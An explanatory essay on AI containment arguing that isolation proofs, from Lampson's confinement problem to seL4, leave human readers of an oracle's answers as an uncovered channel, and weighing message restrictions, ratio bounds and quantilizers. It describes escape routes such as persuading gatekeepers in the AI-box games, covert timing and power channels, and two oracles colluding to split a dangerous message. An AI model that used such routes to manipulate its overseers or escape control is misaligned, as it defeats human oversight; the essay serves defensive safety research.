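# Human readers as a channel that isolation proofs for AI systems do not cover

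## Find where an isolation proof stops

An isolation proof is a mathematical proof that a computer system can send information out only through the outputs its design permits. Computer scientists first wanted such proofs to protect secrets on shared computers. AI safety researchers have since taken up the idea as a way to run a powerful AI system while keeping it from acting on the world. The system they usually propose to isolate is an oracle, an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions.

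An oracle is useless unless somebody reads its answers, and a reader may act on them. Its designers therefore deliberately leave a way out of the isolated system through every reader, whether an operator, a customer or someone who gets the answer second-hand. Designers can restrict the interface, meaning the permitted inputs and outputs and the rules on their form, length and timing. It is much less clear whether such restrictions also limit what readers come to believe, what they do on the system's advice, and how far the effects spread through other people.

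In an invented example, a drug laboratory keeps an AI system, here called the sealed assistant, on a computer with one screen and no network connection. Twelve chemists share a list of 1,024 candidate compounds, far more than they can make. They type in their latest test results, and the screen shows which compound to make next, with a few lines of reasons.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave the problem of isolation its classic form. It describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on his confidential data. The customer wants the result back, and he wants the service to pass nothing to anyone else, especially its owner. Lampson calls a program confined if it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

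Lampson listed the leaks he could think of and sorted them into three kinds. The service can write data into storage that its owner reads later, such as a temporary file. It can hide data in a message that the owner has a right to receive, such as the bill. He estimated that even a bill in a tightly restricted form could carry a few bits or tens of bits. Or it can use a covert channel, a route that was not meant for communication but can carry information out of the system. For example, a program can vary how hard it works the machine, which changes how fast everything else runs, and an accomplice that watches the machine's performance can read a message from the changes. Such a channel may be very slow, but suitable coding makes it reliable as long as there is any effect at all. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

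His remedy for bills and covert channels was "masking", which means that the customer determines what goes into them. The customer computes the bill himself from published specifications, and the operating system slows the program down or adds spurious activity until its visible behaviour fits the pattern the customer specified. If that is too inefficient, the customer can settle for an upper limit on how much a covert channel carries. Masking cannot extend to the answer itself, because a customer who could fix the answer in advance would not need the service.

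Lampson had good reason not to restrict the answer a program returns to its caller, because the data belonged to the caller and returning a result to its owner leaks nothing. His problem assumes the recipient can be trusted with whatever the program produces. He saw that a service might also harm its customer by not performing as advertised, but he set that aside as a separate problem with no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He added that the customer at least keeps the incorrect outputs as evidence for a claim.

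That consolation is weaker when the output is advice. A chemist can record everything the screen showed, but the record helps only someone who can tell that the advice was bad. If the advice has changed the chemist's mind, the chemist may no longer see a reason to suspect it. Bad advice may also harm people who never agreed to use the program.

### Noninterference and its exception

Proving that a program sends nothing out requires an exact definition of sending nothing. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the definition that later work builds on, called noninterference. The paper describes a system as an abstract machine with states, commands and users, where a user may be a person or a running program. Each command moves the machine from one state to the next, and every user sees some output in each state.

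Let w be a history, that is, a sequence of commands, each with the name of the user who issued it. Let see(w, u) be what user u sees after that history, and let purge(w, G) be the same history with every command from the group G struck out. Then G does not interfere with another group, G′, exactly when

see(w, u) = see(purge(w, G), u)  for every history w and every user u in G′.

In words, nothing that members of G do makes any difference to what members of G′ see.

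Now treat the sealed assistant as a user whose commands to the machine take the form "show this message". If it did not interfere with the chemists, their screen would look the same whether or not the assistant had ever run, and the laboratory would have no use for it. A system that must answer questions cannot satisfy plain noninterference towards the people who ask them. Its designers have to write an exception into the policy, and Goguen and Meseguer give the form for one, which they call channel control. One picks a set of commands, A, as the channel, and strikes out only those commands of G that lie outside A. With A as the "show" commands, the requirement for each chemist u becomes

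see(w, u) = see(purge(w, assistant's commands outside A), u)  for every history w.

The assistant can then affect what the chemists see only through the "show" commands. Those commands remain on both sides of the equation, so the equation doesn't limit the messages they carry. A designer who wants such a limit must add a further rule to the interface.

The definition also does not cover what a chemist does after reading the assistant's message. Goguen and Meseguer remark that users can presumably get information outside the system as well, and that they do not attempt to describe this. Enlarging the model to include the chemist's actions does not fix the omission. Their framework is intended for systems with manual parts too, so the model could include the laboratory's paper order book. The assistant shows "make compound 417", a chemist writes an order for the ingredients, and a storekeeper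 reads the order. Deleting the assistant's command from the history, as the definition requires, leaves the chemist's order in place, so the storekeeper sees the same order with or without the command. By the definition the assistant does not interfere with the storekeeper, although without the message there would have been no order.

This odd-looking result holds because purging leaves everyone else's commands unchanged. The equation covers all histories, including those in which people act for no reason, and nothing in it links what a person sees to what that person does next. A modeller could add such a link, such as a rule that chemists order whatever the screen recommends. The claim of noninterference with the storekeeper would then be false, as it should be, because the laboratory installed the assistant to change what its chemists make. But the rule would be a claim about how twelve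 people behave, and no one can establish that by studying the machine.

### What seL4's proofs cover

The best-developed isolation proofs for working software concern seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. The seL4 proofs are machine-checked, meaning a computer program has verified each step.

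The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* states that the kernel's code has been proved to behave exactly as its specification prescribes. In the configurations with security proofs, the kernel also prevents a program from changing data without authorisation (integrity), interfering with other programs' access to resources (availability), and learning other programs' information without authorisation (confidentiality). The Foundation reports no functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the first proof in 2009, which is strong evidence by any engineering standard.

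Confidentiality is the property closest to an isolation proof, and *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, describes how they established it for the kernel's C code. They divide the machine into partitions and write a policy that lists which partitions may send information to which others. They assume that, after start-up, all software outside the kernel is malicious, works together, and has full knowledge of the system's code and configuration.

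Their theorem compares two possible states of the machine. Suppose the states agree on the scheduler's private data and on the contents of some partition p and of every partition from which the policy lets information reach p over the next n steps. Then the contents of p are the same in both after n steps. Information that the policy keeps from p therefore does not affect p's contents.

The theorem holds only if the kernel starts in a consistent state, its actual permissions match the written policy, the timer is the only device that can interrupt, and no program can destroy a link between partitions. Murray and colleagues added the last condition because destroying a one-way link is a signal that both ends can notice.

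The laboratory could build the sealed assistant on such a kernel, with the assistant in one partition, the program that drives the screen in a second, and a maintenance program in a third. The policy would let information flow from the assistant to the screen program, but not from either of them to the maintenance program. The theorem would then guarantee that nothing in the assistant's memory affects the maintenance program's contents. It would not guarantee this for the screen program, because the policy permits that flow, and it would not cover the chemist reading the screen, because the chemist is not a partition.

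Every such proof also rests on assumptions about the physical machine. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them: correct hardware, correct start-up code (about 1,200 lines), correct hand-written assembly code (about 340 lines on Arm processors), and no misbehaving devices with direct access to memory. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the formal model of the hardware captures every relevant information channel. The Foundation says this last assumption is false. Timing channels lie outside the model, and the Foundation writes that information-flow proofs in general "can never be absolute".

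The project continues to narrow these gaps. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the company Proofcraft has completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. The Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists confidentiality proofs for one 32-bit Arm board and one 64-bit RISC-V board, but only functional correctness for 64-bit x86, the processor family in most desktop computers. Heiser noted that, as of March 2026, the verification applied only to single-core configurations. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection*, Sison (2026) listed verified protection against timing leaks among the next steps.

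Faults turn up in the parts that the proofs assume to be correct. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible crash in operations on the processor's cache. For the following release, the developers audited code that the proofs don't cover, with a number of reports from the AI company Anthropic.

### The boundary of the sealed assistant

This table shows where the isolation proof stops for the laboratory. The left column assumes that the engineers have configured the kernel as the theorems require.

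| What the proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The assistant's information reaches no forbidden partition through storage that the kernel controls. | Signals in timing, power use or heat |
| The assistant changes no data that its permissions do not let it change. | Faults in the hardware or start-up code |
| The assistant's messages go to the screen program and to no other program. | Whether a message is true, and whether its advice is good |
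| These limits hold even if the assistant's code is hostile. | What a chemist believes, wants or does after reading |
| The limits hold for as long as the machine runs as modelled. | What chemists tell colleagues, publish, or decide on others' behalf |

The first two entries in the right-hand column are engineering gaps. Better hardware models and further proofs could move some of them to the left, as work on seL4 is doing, but they would not move the last two. Even if every assumption about the machine were true and every covert channel were closed, a chemist would still read the screen and go to work at the bench, and everything that happens after that belongs in the right-hand column.

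Someone who reads "proved secure" may expect more than the proof covers. Heiser points out that nobody can prove that a specification has all the properties people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. One such expectation is that a system is safe even though people read its answers. Before anyone can test that, let alone prove it, someone has to restate it as a claim about particular effects on particular people.

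Effects can pass through the chemists by three routes. The first is persuasion, in which an output changes what a reader believes or wants. For example, the screen shows reasons to think that compound 417 is less toxic than its relatives, and a chemist who had doubted this comes to believe it. Persuasion is also the route in the AI-box experiments, role-plays in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it.

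Advice-following means doing what an output recommends, whether or not the reader's beliefs or wishes have changed. For example, a second chemist makes compound 88 because the screen recommends it, though she had no opinion of the compound before and still has none.

Downstream amplification is the growth of an output's effect as readers repeat the output, build on it or use it to make decisions for others. For example, the head of the group sees a recommendation for compound 600 and commits the spring's budget to the whole family of related compounds. Five colleagues who never saw the recommendation then spend three months making those compounds.

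These routes can operate at the same time, and a measure that narrows one may not narrow another. If the screen showed only a number from 1 to 1,024, the assistant would have little room to argue for anything, but the chemist on Friday evening would still make compound 88, and the head of the group could still risk a budget on the number 600.

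## Trace how readers carry effects out of an isolated system

A chemist who makes compound 88 because a screen showed the number 88 has carried an effect out of the sealed assistant without any covert channel. The argument that something like this happens with every isolated system worth running has four premises:

1. An isolated system is useful only if somebody reads its answers.
2. Reading those answers changes what some readers do.
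3. What those readers do changes the world outside the system.
4. Some of the possible changes are harmful, and the isolation proof does not rule them out.

The first three claims imply that a useful isolated system changes the outside world through its readers. Together with the fourth, they imply that an isolation proof alone cannot show that the system is safe. They do not imply that harm is likely, which depends on who the readers are, what they ask and what they have the power to do.

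Premises 1 and 2 are more closely connected than they look. Decision theory measures the value of an answer by how much better the reader can choose after seeing it. Suppose a reader must choose an action a, the result depends on some unknown fact s, u(a, s) is how good the result is, and m is the answer the system gives. Then

value of the answer = E_m[ max_a E(u(a, s) | m) ] − max_a E(u(a, s)).

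The first term is the best result the reader can expect after reading, averaged over the answers the system might give. The second is the best result the reader can expect without reading. If the same action is best whatever the answer is, the two terms are equal and the answer has no value for the decision. Suppose the chemists' own best guess has a 5% chance of working, while the compounds on the screen work 20% of the time. The laboratory gains the extra 15 percentage points only when it makes the compound on the screen instead of its own choice. A designer who stopped the screen from changing what the chemists make would also remove the gain.

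Few laboratories would pay for a sealed AI system just to read its output out of interest, though people do read some things that way. A mathematician, for example, may enjoy a proof and do nothing about it.

If a machine replaces the people in premise 1 and carries out the answers, it takes over the reader's part, and the system acts on the world more directly than before. Running the system only to test it does not remove the readers either. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) treat containment mainly as a way to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. They point out that a system that knows about the test will probably try to pass, even if it lacks the property the developers are testing for. A test result is thus an answer with very few readers but possibly very large effects, because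 the developers use it to decide what to do with the system next.

### The leakproof ideal

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the core of this argument in 2010, when he considered building advanced AI inside a simulated world whose laws would prevent anything in it from acting on ours. He called the ideal version leakproof and concluded that a truly leakproof system is either impossible or pointless. To be useful, or even interesting, the system must affect us, and we must at least be able to observe it. Once we observe it, information has come out and affected us.

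Chalmers also made a much stronger claim, that a system far more intelligent than people, communicating with them and aiming to leave, would get out. He reasoned that people control the way out, and that a system that understood human psychology well enough could work out which messages would lead them to open it. The dilemma applies to any useful system, even one as modest as the sealed assistant, but the claim about escape is a forecast about a kind of system that nobody had built. The only experiments he cited for it were the AI-box games.

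He still thought isolation was worth trying with early systems, since people could study them for a while without giving them control of anything. For that to work, he argued, designers must also limit what reaches the system, by not talking to it directly and by giving it as little information about people as they can. An assistant that answers chemists' questions fails the first condition.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) set out to formalise Chalmers's problem and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. His approach was to weaken premise 2 by restricting how much the system can communicate. He claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm while people benefited from the system. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he calls secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes that the protocol will give researchers a little more time.

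Babcock and his co-authors write that a system allowed to answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions can't talk its way out, but is also much less useful and much harder to develop and study. This makes Chalmers's dilemma a matter of degree, since designers give up some usefulness each time they reduce what readers see. In their account, the container only enforces a policy about who may communicate with the system and through what medium, and the developers have to choose that policy. Babcock and his co-authors advise against two-way conversation with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence, and above a higher level they would treat even log files with great care. They don't define either level.

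A year later, the same three researchers warned in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) that a system might reach distant strangers as well as its operators, for instance by varying its power use or hiding messages in images. A non-expert might then release it by doing something that looks harmless, such as plugging something in. An isolation proof helps here to the extent that it closes the covert channels to strangers.

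The guidelines also treat information about the staff as sensitive, along with books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship, because a system could use this material to manipulate people. The laboratory could easily follow this advice, since the assistant needs test results, not the chemists' names or ambitions. The advice is harder to follow for developers who want an AI system to learn what people value, because, as Babcock and colleagues note, the same information is useful for manipulating them. Even an assistant that has no information about its readers can recommend a compound, which they can then make.

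### The AI-box experiments

Many people reject premise 2 because they think a reader can always refuse. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, began testing this objection with the AI-box experiments. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone can let the AI out. The two talk in a private text chat.

The conversation lasts at least two hours. The gatekeeper may decide in advance never to give in and may resist by any means, including flat refusal and dropping out of character, but must keep talking. The AI player pays the gatekeeper an agreed sum if the gatekeeper holds out. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. Within the game, the AI player decides the result of every test, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one that works. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper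 knowingly and voluntarily decides to release the AI. Afterwards, the players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more.

Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules only after the first two games. The players in those games had agreed on secrecy and a minimum time, though he reports following the AI player's rules in both. He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for 10 dollars and David McFadzean in July for 20 dollars, and both let him out. His essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

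According to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, Justin Corwin ran 26 AI box games with no time limit. A player who calls himself Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported two victories in September 2013, after a defeat that January. He won one as the gatekeeper and the other as the AI, so the AI was released in only one of them. Someone who played the AI and lost described the game in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*.

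| AI player | Games | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | Released in both |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | Released in one, kept in twice |
| Corwin | 26 | Released in many but not all; no exact count |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 2 | Kept in once, released once |
| Player in *I played as AI in AI box* | 1 | Kept in |

The table leaves out games that are hard to classify. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another game in which the gatekeeper released the AI, while a commenter on the frustrated player's post says he has never lost as gatekeeper. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* reports one observer's impression that the AI player wins about half the time.

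### How much the games can show

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He designed the game to answer people who said they could not imagine any words that would make them release an AI. One release is enough to answer them, provided the players reported it honestly. The games therefore count against assuming that a gatekeeper will always refuse. They do not show that people usually give in, and several gatekeepers did not.

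Secrecy limits what anyone else can learn from a release. Yudkowsky imposed it so that sceptics could not read the conversation and say they would have resisted that approach. It also keeps outsiders from learning why the gatekeeper gave in. One gatekeeper may have changed his mind about the danger, another may have been tired, and a third may have wanted to help make a public point about AI risk. Only some of these reasons would apply to an operator at work. Nobody can use a secret conversation to train operators, either. As a partial remedy, Hal Finney, a reader of Yudkowsky's page, suggested interviewing the gatekeeper publicly before the game so that others could see how firm the commitment had been.

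Yudkowsky's gatekeepers also selected themselves, and his stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded. By his account, the people behind the later, high-stakes games were less sincere about this and mostly curious. His results got worse in those games, but the stakes, the opponents and perhaps his own state of mind had all changed at once, so nobody can tell which mattered. Corwin's gatekeepers were selected differently, because he chose whom to approach. All of these gatekeepers were willing to spend hours arguing about a hypothetical AI, and it isn't obvious whether that makes a person easier or harder to persuade than a laboratory technician.

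Even without these problems, there would be too few games to estimate the release rate well. If Yudkowsky's five games had been independent trials on a random sample of people, three releases would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true rate. A safety claim needs a long series without a release. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of sessions end in release would take about 300 consecutive sessions without one, and the result would apply only to gatekeepers and persuaders like the ones in the test. Controlled trials with real language models are a much better source for rates of persuasion.

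The game also differs from real work in ways that could make refusing either harder or easier for an operator. A gatekeeper has to hold out for an afternoon against another human being, while an operator might have to do so every working day for years, possibly against something more capable. But a gatekeeper knows that nothing will happen if the AI gets out, and an operator who believed that release would be a catastrophe would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

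*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* raises a good doubt about the reported successes: if a few hours of talk could wear down a firm commitment, the world ought to look different. Part of the answer may be that the rules remove protections people normally have. A prison guard can walk away from a prisoner who is talking to him, can ask a colleague, and has no authority to release anyone. If these protections explain why prisoners seldom talk their way out, their failure to do so supports the case for good institutions but is little evidence of one person's power to refuse.

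A gatekeeper in the AI box game can win by saying "no" for two hours, so a commenter on *The hardcore AI box experiment* may well be right that the role is trivially easy for anyone who really wants to win. The same strategy does not work for an oracle that people want to use. Its operators never need to release it, so they can decide in advance to refuse every request for release, but they would get nothing from it if they also refused every answer. The chemists have to accept most of the good recommendations and reject the bad ones, and they cannot tell which are which through resolve alone.

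### Few readers, and readers in committees

Even if people in general can be persuaded, developers might be able to choose people who are harder to persuade. Babcock and colleagues argue in their 2017 guidelines that ordinary security training has to reach laypeople across a large company, whereas very few people need to deal directly with an AGI, and its developers can screen and train them carefully. But these people might face "extremely clever trickery". Developers would also have to consider an employee who frees the system on ideological grounds, and outsiders who undermine the containment through espionage.

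It is reasonable to hope that screened and trained staff would resist manipulation, but nobody has tested this. The guidelines describe encouraging progress on the human side, referring to Yampolskiy's proposals to limit communication. They also say that nobody has yet explored countermeasures to the strategies people use in AI-box games, or studied how a system might lead people to open a container by accident.

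Training also has limited use. The laboratory could train twelve chemists never to connect the assistant to a network, and it could probably check that they had learned this. But training them to recognise a bad recommendation works only where they have some independent way of judging the compound. Screening the chemists does not address people who learn of the output second-hand. The head of the group may never see the assistant's output and still commit the spring's budget because a carefully selected chemist told her about it.

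A commenter on the frustrated player's post would go further and let only people who cannot free the system talk to it. In the laboratory, this might mean that the chemists who read the screen leave ordering to people who cannot see it. The separation would make an impulsive decision less likely. But the people placing orders would still need a reason to choose one compound over another, and for the assistant to be useful, that reason has to come from its answers.

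Committees can weaken premise 3, because one person's change of mind does not change the world if others have to agree before anything happens. Suppose three people must all approve a proposal, and each would wrongly approve a bad one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a bad proposal gets through one time in 1,000. If they all read the same message and the same reasons mislead all of them, it gets through one time in 10. A real committee will fall between these figures, and how close it comes to the better one depends on whether its members have other sources of information and form their views separately.

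The AI-box games provide no evidence either way on this, because the rules exclude committees. A single gatekeeper plays and may not consult friends during the game. Another commenter on the same post said that in reality he would respond to much of what an AI might say by thinking about it overnight and asking other clever people, which the game does not allow. Yudkowsky listed several variants for others to try, including a majority vote and a committee whose members the AI can approach in secret, but said he had no time to run them himself.

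A committee seems best suited to decisions that are rare, easy to recognise and hard to reverse, such as releasing the system. The daily choice of compound has none of these qualities, and a laboratory that convened three people for each one would soon approve the list unread or stop using the assistant. Commercial pressure also pushes towards less oversight. A commenter on *AI box experiment are people still interested* argues that whoever boxes less will probably have the more effective AI, so somebody will loosen the constraints. Babcock and colleagues likewise expect that developers in a race would not adopt the heaviest forms of containment, because they would fall behind.

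### Harm without release

The frustrated AI player lost after two hours and twenty minutes, with the AI still in its box. The gatekeeper had behaved like a bureaucracy, referring suggestions to other people and returning with more questions. But the gatekeeper had also given the AI the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and round-the-clock video from mobile phone users, and had released nanobots the AI designed into the atmosphere after imaginary engineers checked the design. The player acknowledged that this would amount to an escape in real life, although under the rules the gatekeeper had won.

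Yudkowsky's protocol says that if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to get loose, the AI player still has not won. This rule is sensible for a game about whether a person can be talked into a deliberate release, but it makes the win rate a poor measure of safety, because a gatekeeper can refuse release to the end and still carry out everything else the AI proposes. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made the general point in 2012 that an oracle need not leave its cage to have great influence.

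The system can influence readers without deceiving them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists three ways people remain vulnerable to a confined oracle: traps, social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and dependence on it. Dependence could develop from a long run of excellent answers. If the assistant's compounds keep working, the chemists may stop maintaining the skills and records they would need to choose compounds themselves, and they would then struggle to notice when its answers got worse.

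A true and welcome answer can also do harm. Suppose the chemists ask which of the 1,024 compounds is most likely to relieve severe pain, and the screen shows 417. The laboratory makes the compound, it succeeds in trials, and it relieves patients who had suffered for years. But compound 417 is also highly addictive and easy to make from cheap ingredients, and within a few years people are making it in kitchens and dying of it. The assistant had no data on addiction, and nobody asked about it. Its answer was correct, nobody manipulated the chemists, and they did the work the laboratory hired them to do.

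None of the defences against release would have made much difference here. The chemists had no reason to refuse, since the advice was good by the standard they were using. Training against manipulation would not have helped, because there was no manipulation to detect. A committee that asked only whether 417 relieved pain would have approved it unanimously. Asking a wider question, or testing for addictiveness before the compound left the laboratory, might have helped, but both depend on somebody having thought of that harm.

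The argument applies to anything people read, including a chemistry textbook that could have led to the same deaths. One can fairly object that this makes the conclusion trivial, since every book would then count as a leak, but this objection doesn't dispute any of the four premises. The argument is only that nobody should use an AI system's isolation to vouch for its readers, just as nobody vouches for a textbook by pointing out that it has no network connection.

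The comparison shows what people do rely on with books. The text stays the same after publication, so critics can examine exactly what readers saw, and some of its many readers know enough to object. The sealed assistant writes its answer for one chemist, in response to her latest results, and she may be the only person who ever sees it. The laboratory could recover some of the protection by keeping every answer and having a second chemist read it before anyone acts. It could also have the assistant print one fixed ranking of all 1,024 compounds for everyone to inspect, but the chemists would then lose the advice that responds to each new result, which was their reason for consulting the assistant.

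## Restrict which messages can be sent

A milder restriction than one fixed ranking is to have the assistant show only the number of a single compound after each new result, with no reasons. The assistant would then have only 1,024 possible messages, and the chemists could look at them all before switching it on.

Designers can restrict messages by allowing only short answers or by keeping answers close to what a trusted source would have sent. Both restrictions rest on the same inequality, which, unlike an isolation proof, covers what happens after somebody reads the answer.

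### Short answers from a fixed list

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discussed an oracle that could answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) described a more general low-bandwidth oracle, which must pick its answer from a list its designers drew up beforehand. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and eager to escape, and that at least one conceivable output would lead people to release it. The designers must keep every such output off the list, perhaps by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This test only screens for messages that would lead people to release the oracle, so an answer can pass it and still do harm in other ways.

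The oracle also has to earn its reward one question at a time. It answers, people act on the answer and see what happens, and the reward arrives before the next question. Suppose L is a list of companies and the question is whose stock will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the place that the chosen company, o, takes in the week's ranking. Naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0. An oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions might instead give a series of answers that are harmless one at a time and dangerous together.

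Two separate oracles could do the same. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check the first half and reward the first oracle before they run the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when somebody reads the whole message. A pair of answers from L may therefore be dangerous even if every answer in L is safe on its own.

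This could happen in a laboratory even if the assistant isn't plotting anything. Suppose compounds 212 and 891 are each harmless, but waste from 891 explodes when poured onto waste from 212. A chemist who reviewed the list one compound at a time would approve both. If the screen then shows 212 on Monday and 891 on Tuesday, and the waste from both goes into the same container, it will explode.

People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers before it gets its reward, so an answer can also make itself true. If the oracle names a stock, investors may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids the problem by earning rewards only for answers that nobody reads. When success is hard to judge, as in choosing a research project, they suggest funding a second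 project at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two results. The laboratory could likewise sometimes make a randomly chosen compound alongside the recommended one, which would also give it a record of what follows from random recommendations.

### The ratio bound

The chemists can look through the 1,024 compound numbers and still not be certain that none is dangerous. Even if they know only that dangerous ones are rare, they can calculate a limit on the harm.

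Pick a particular harm, such as a death outside the laboratory, and let h(m) be the probability of that harm if the screen shows message m to a given chemist on a given day. If there are N allowed messages and the screen showed one of them at random, the probability of harm would be

a = (h(1) + h(2) + … + h(N)) / N.

Probabilities are never negative, so no single h(m) can exceed the sum of them all, and that sum is N × a. Therefore

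h(m) ≤ N × a  for every message m.

However the assistant chooses from the list, the harm is at most N times as likely as it would be if the message were drawn at random. This is a ratio bound, which guarantees that an event is at most c times as likely under the system's outputs as under a reference source of outputs. Here c is N and the reference source is the random draw.

If a compound number chosen at random would cause the harm with a probability of one in a million, the most dangerous of the 1,024 numbers would cause it with a probability of at most 1,024 in a million, or about one in a thousand. The probability reaches this limit when only one of the numbers can cause the harm. The limit holds whatever the assistant's goals or intelligence, because even a superintelligent system can choose only from the same 1,024 messages.

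The limit weakens quickly when several answers can combine to cause harm. Two compound numbers make 1,024 × 1,024 possible pairs, or about 1.05 million. If the only dangerous pair is 212 followed by 891, a random pair causes an explosion about one time in a million, but an assistant could cause one every time by choosing that pair. With three linked answers, the risk can be up to N³ times the average. This limit holds even if the assistant waits for each test result before it chooses the next compound.

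| What the screen may show | Possible outputs | Highest probability that a one-in-a-million average allows |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 3 | 3 in a million |
| One compound number | 1,024 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two linked compound numbers | About 1.05 million | 100% |
| Three linked compound numbers | About 1.07 billion | 100% |
| A paragraph of 600 letters and spaces | About 10^859 | 100% |

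In the last three rows the formula gives a number above 1, so it puts no limit on the probability of harm. To get back to a limit of one in a thousand with three linked answers, the laboratory would need to know that random sequences cause harm only about once in a trillion.

Answers that cannot combine are much easier to deal with, because their risks add up instead of multiplying. Suppose that on any working day, whatever has happened before, a random answer would cause harm by itself at most one time in a million. Over 250 working days, the probability that the assistant's answers cause harm is then at most 250 × 0.001024, or about 26%, which is a weak but valid guarantee. Whether answers can combine depends mostly on what the chemists do with them, such as sharing a waste container or planning this week's work around last week's compound.

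The average rate of harm from random answers needs its own evidence. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that this rate is below one in a million, the laboratory would need about three million trials without harm. Good records of 100,000 comparable compounds, none of which had caused the harm, would support only a rate below about 3 in 100,000. Multiplying that by 1,024 gives a limit of about 3%. A smaller figure has to come from knowledge of the chemistry, and it will be only as reliable as that knowledge.

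### Answers close to a trusted source

Random choice makes sense as a comparison for compound numbers, but a random string of letters is nearly always gibberish. For prose, a better reference source is one that people already trust, such as an experienced chemist who writes recommendations. Let R(m) be the probability that this source sends message m, and P(m) the probability that the assistant does. Suppose P(m) ≤ c × R(m) for every message. Multiplying both sides by h(m) and adding up over all messages gives

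Σ P(m) h(m) ≤ c × Σ R(m) h(m).

The left side is the probability of harm from the assistant's messages, and the sum on the right is the probability of harm from the trusted source's messages. The rule for short answers is the special case where R(m) = 1/N for every message, and c = N always works there because P(m) cannot exceed 1.

Jessica Taylor designed quantilizers to meet this condition. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, explains that a quantilizer ranks the reference source's possible actions by how useful it expects them to be, then picks one at random from the top fraction, q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for instance, picks from the best 10%, which makes each of those actions ten times as likely as before and rules out the rest. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 10 times the reference source's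 for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

The same inequality limits the benefits. Raising the success rate from the chemists' 5% to the assistant's 20% requires a factor of at least 4. A quantilizer that used the chemists' guesses as its reference source and ranked them perfectly could reach 20% with q = 1/4. It would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most four in a million. Because no real ranking is perfect, the laboratory would have to choose a smaller q and accept a weaker guarantee. Still, reaching a given success rate weakens the guarantee much less with a good reference source than with a random list.

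Quantilizers are also the most useful systems that can give this guarantee, as Taylor proved and Carey (2019) restates in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. Suppose the designers don't know which messages are dangerous, so they want the guarantee to hold whichever ones are. If the system sent a message m with probability above R(m)/q, the guarantee would fail if m carried all the danger, so R(m)/q is the maximum probability for each message. A quantilizer is the most useful system within these limits because it gives messages their maximum probability, starting with the most useful, until the probabilities add up to 1.

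Many developers already use a similar method called best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the best. An answer can win only if it is among the N drafts, so its chance of winning is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single draft. Best-of-N therefore has a ratio bound of N relative to the model that wrote the drafts. More drafts give the scoring program more choice but weaken the bound in proportion. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports over 90% safe responses with N = 10, compared with 60% for an earlier training method. A forum post, *explained simply quantilizers*, describes a variant that picks at random from the top of the sample.

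Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated movement tasks and a pinball game, using human players as the reference source and giving the systems a deliberately misleading score to pursue. The quantilizers achieved the real goal better than systems that maximised that score. One quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in one task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game, where they did not beat imitation. The quantilizers also learned from a limited set of recorded games and only approximated the ideal. None of the tasks involved anybody reading advice.

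### What the bound assumes about readers

The probability h(m) accounts for every way harm can follow from a message m. The proof uses only this final probability, so it covers persuasion, advice-following, downstream amplification and any route that nobody has thought of. But it requires h(m) to be the same on both sides of the inequality.

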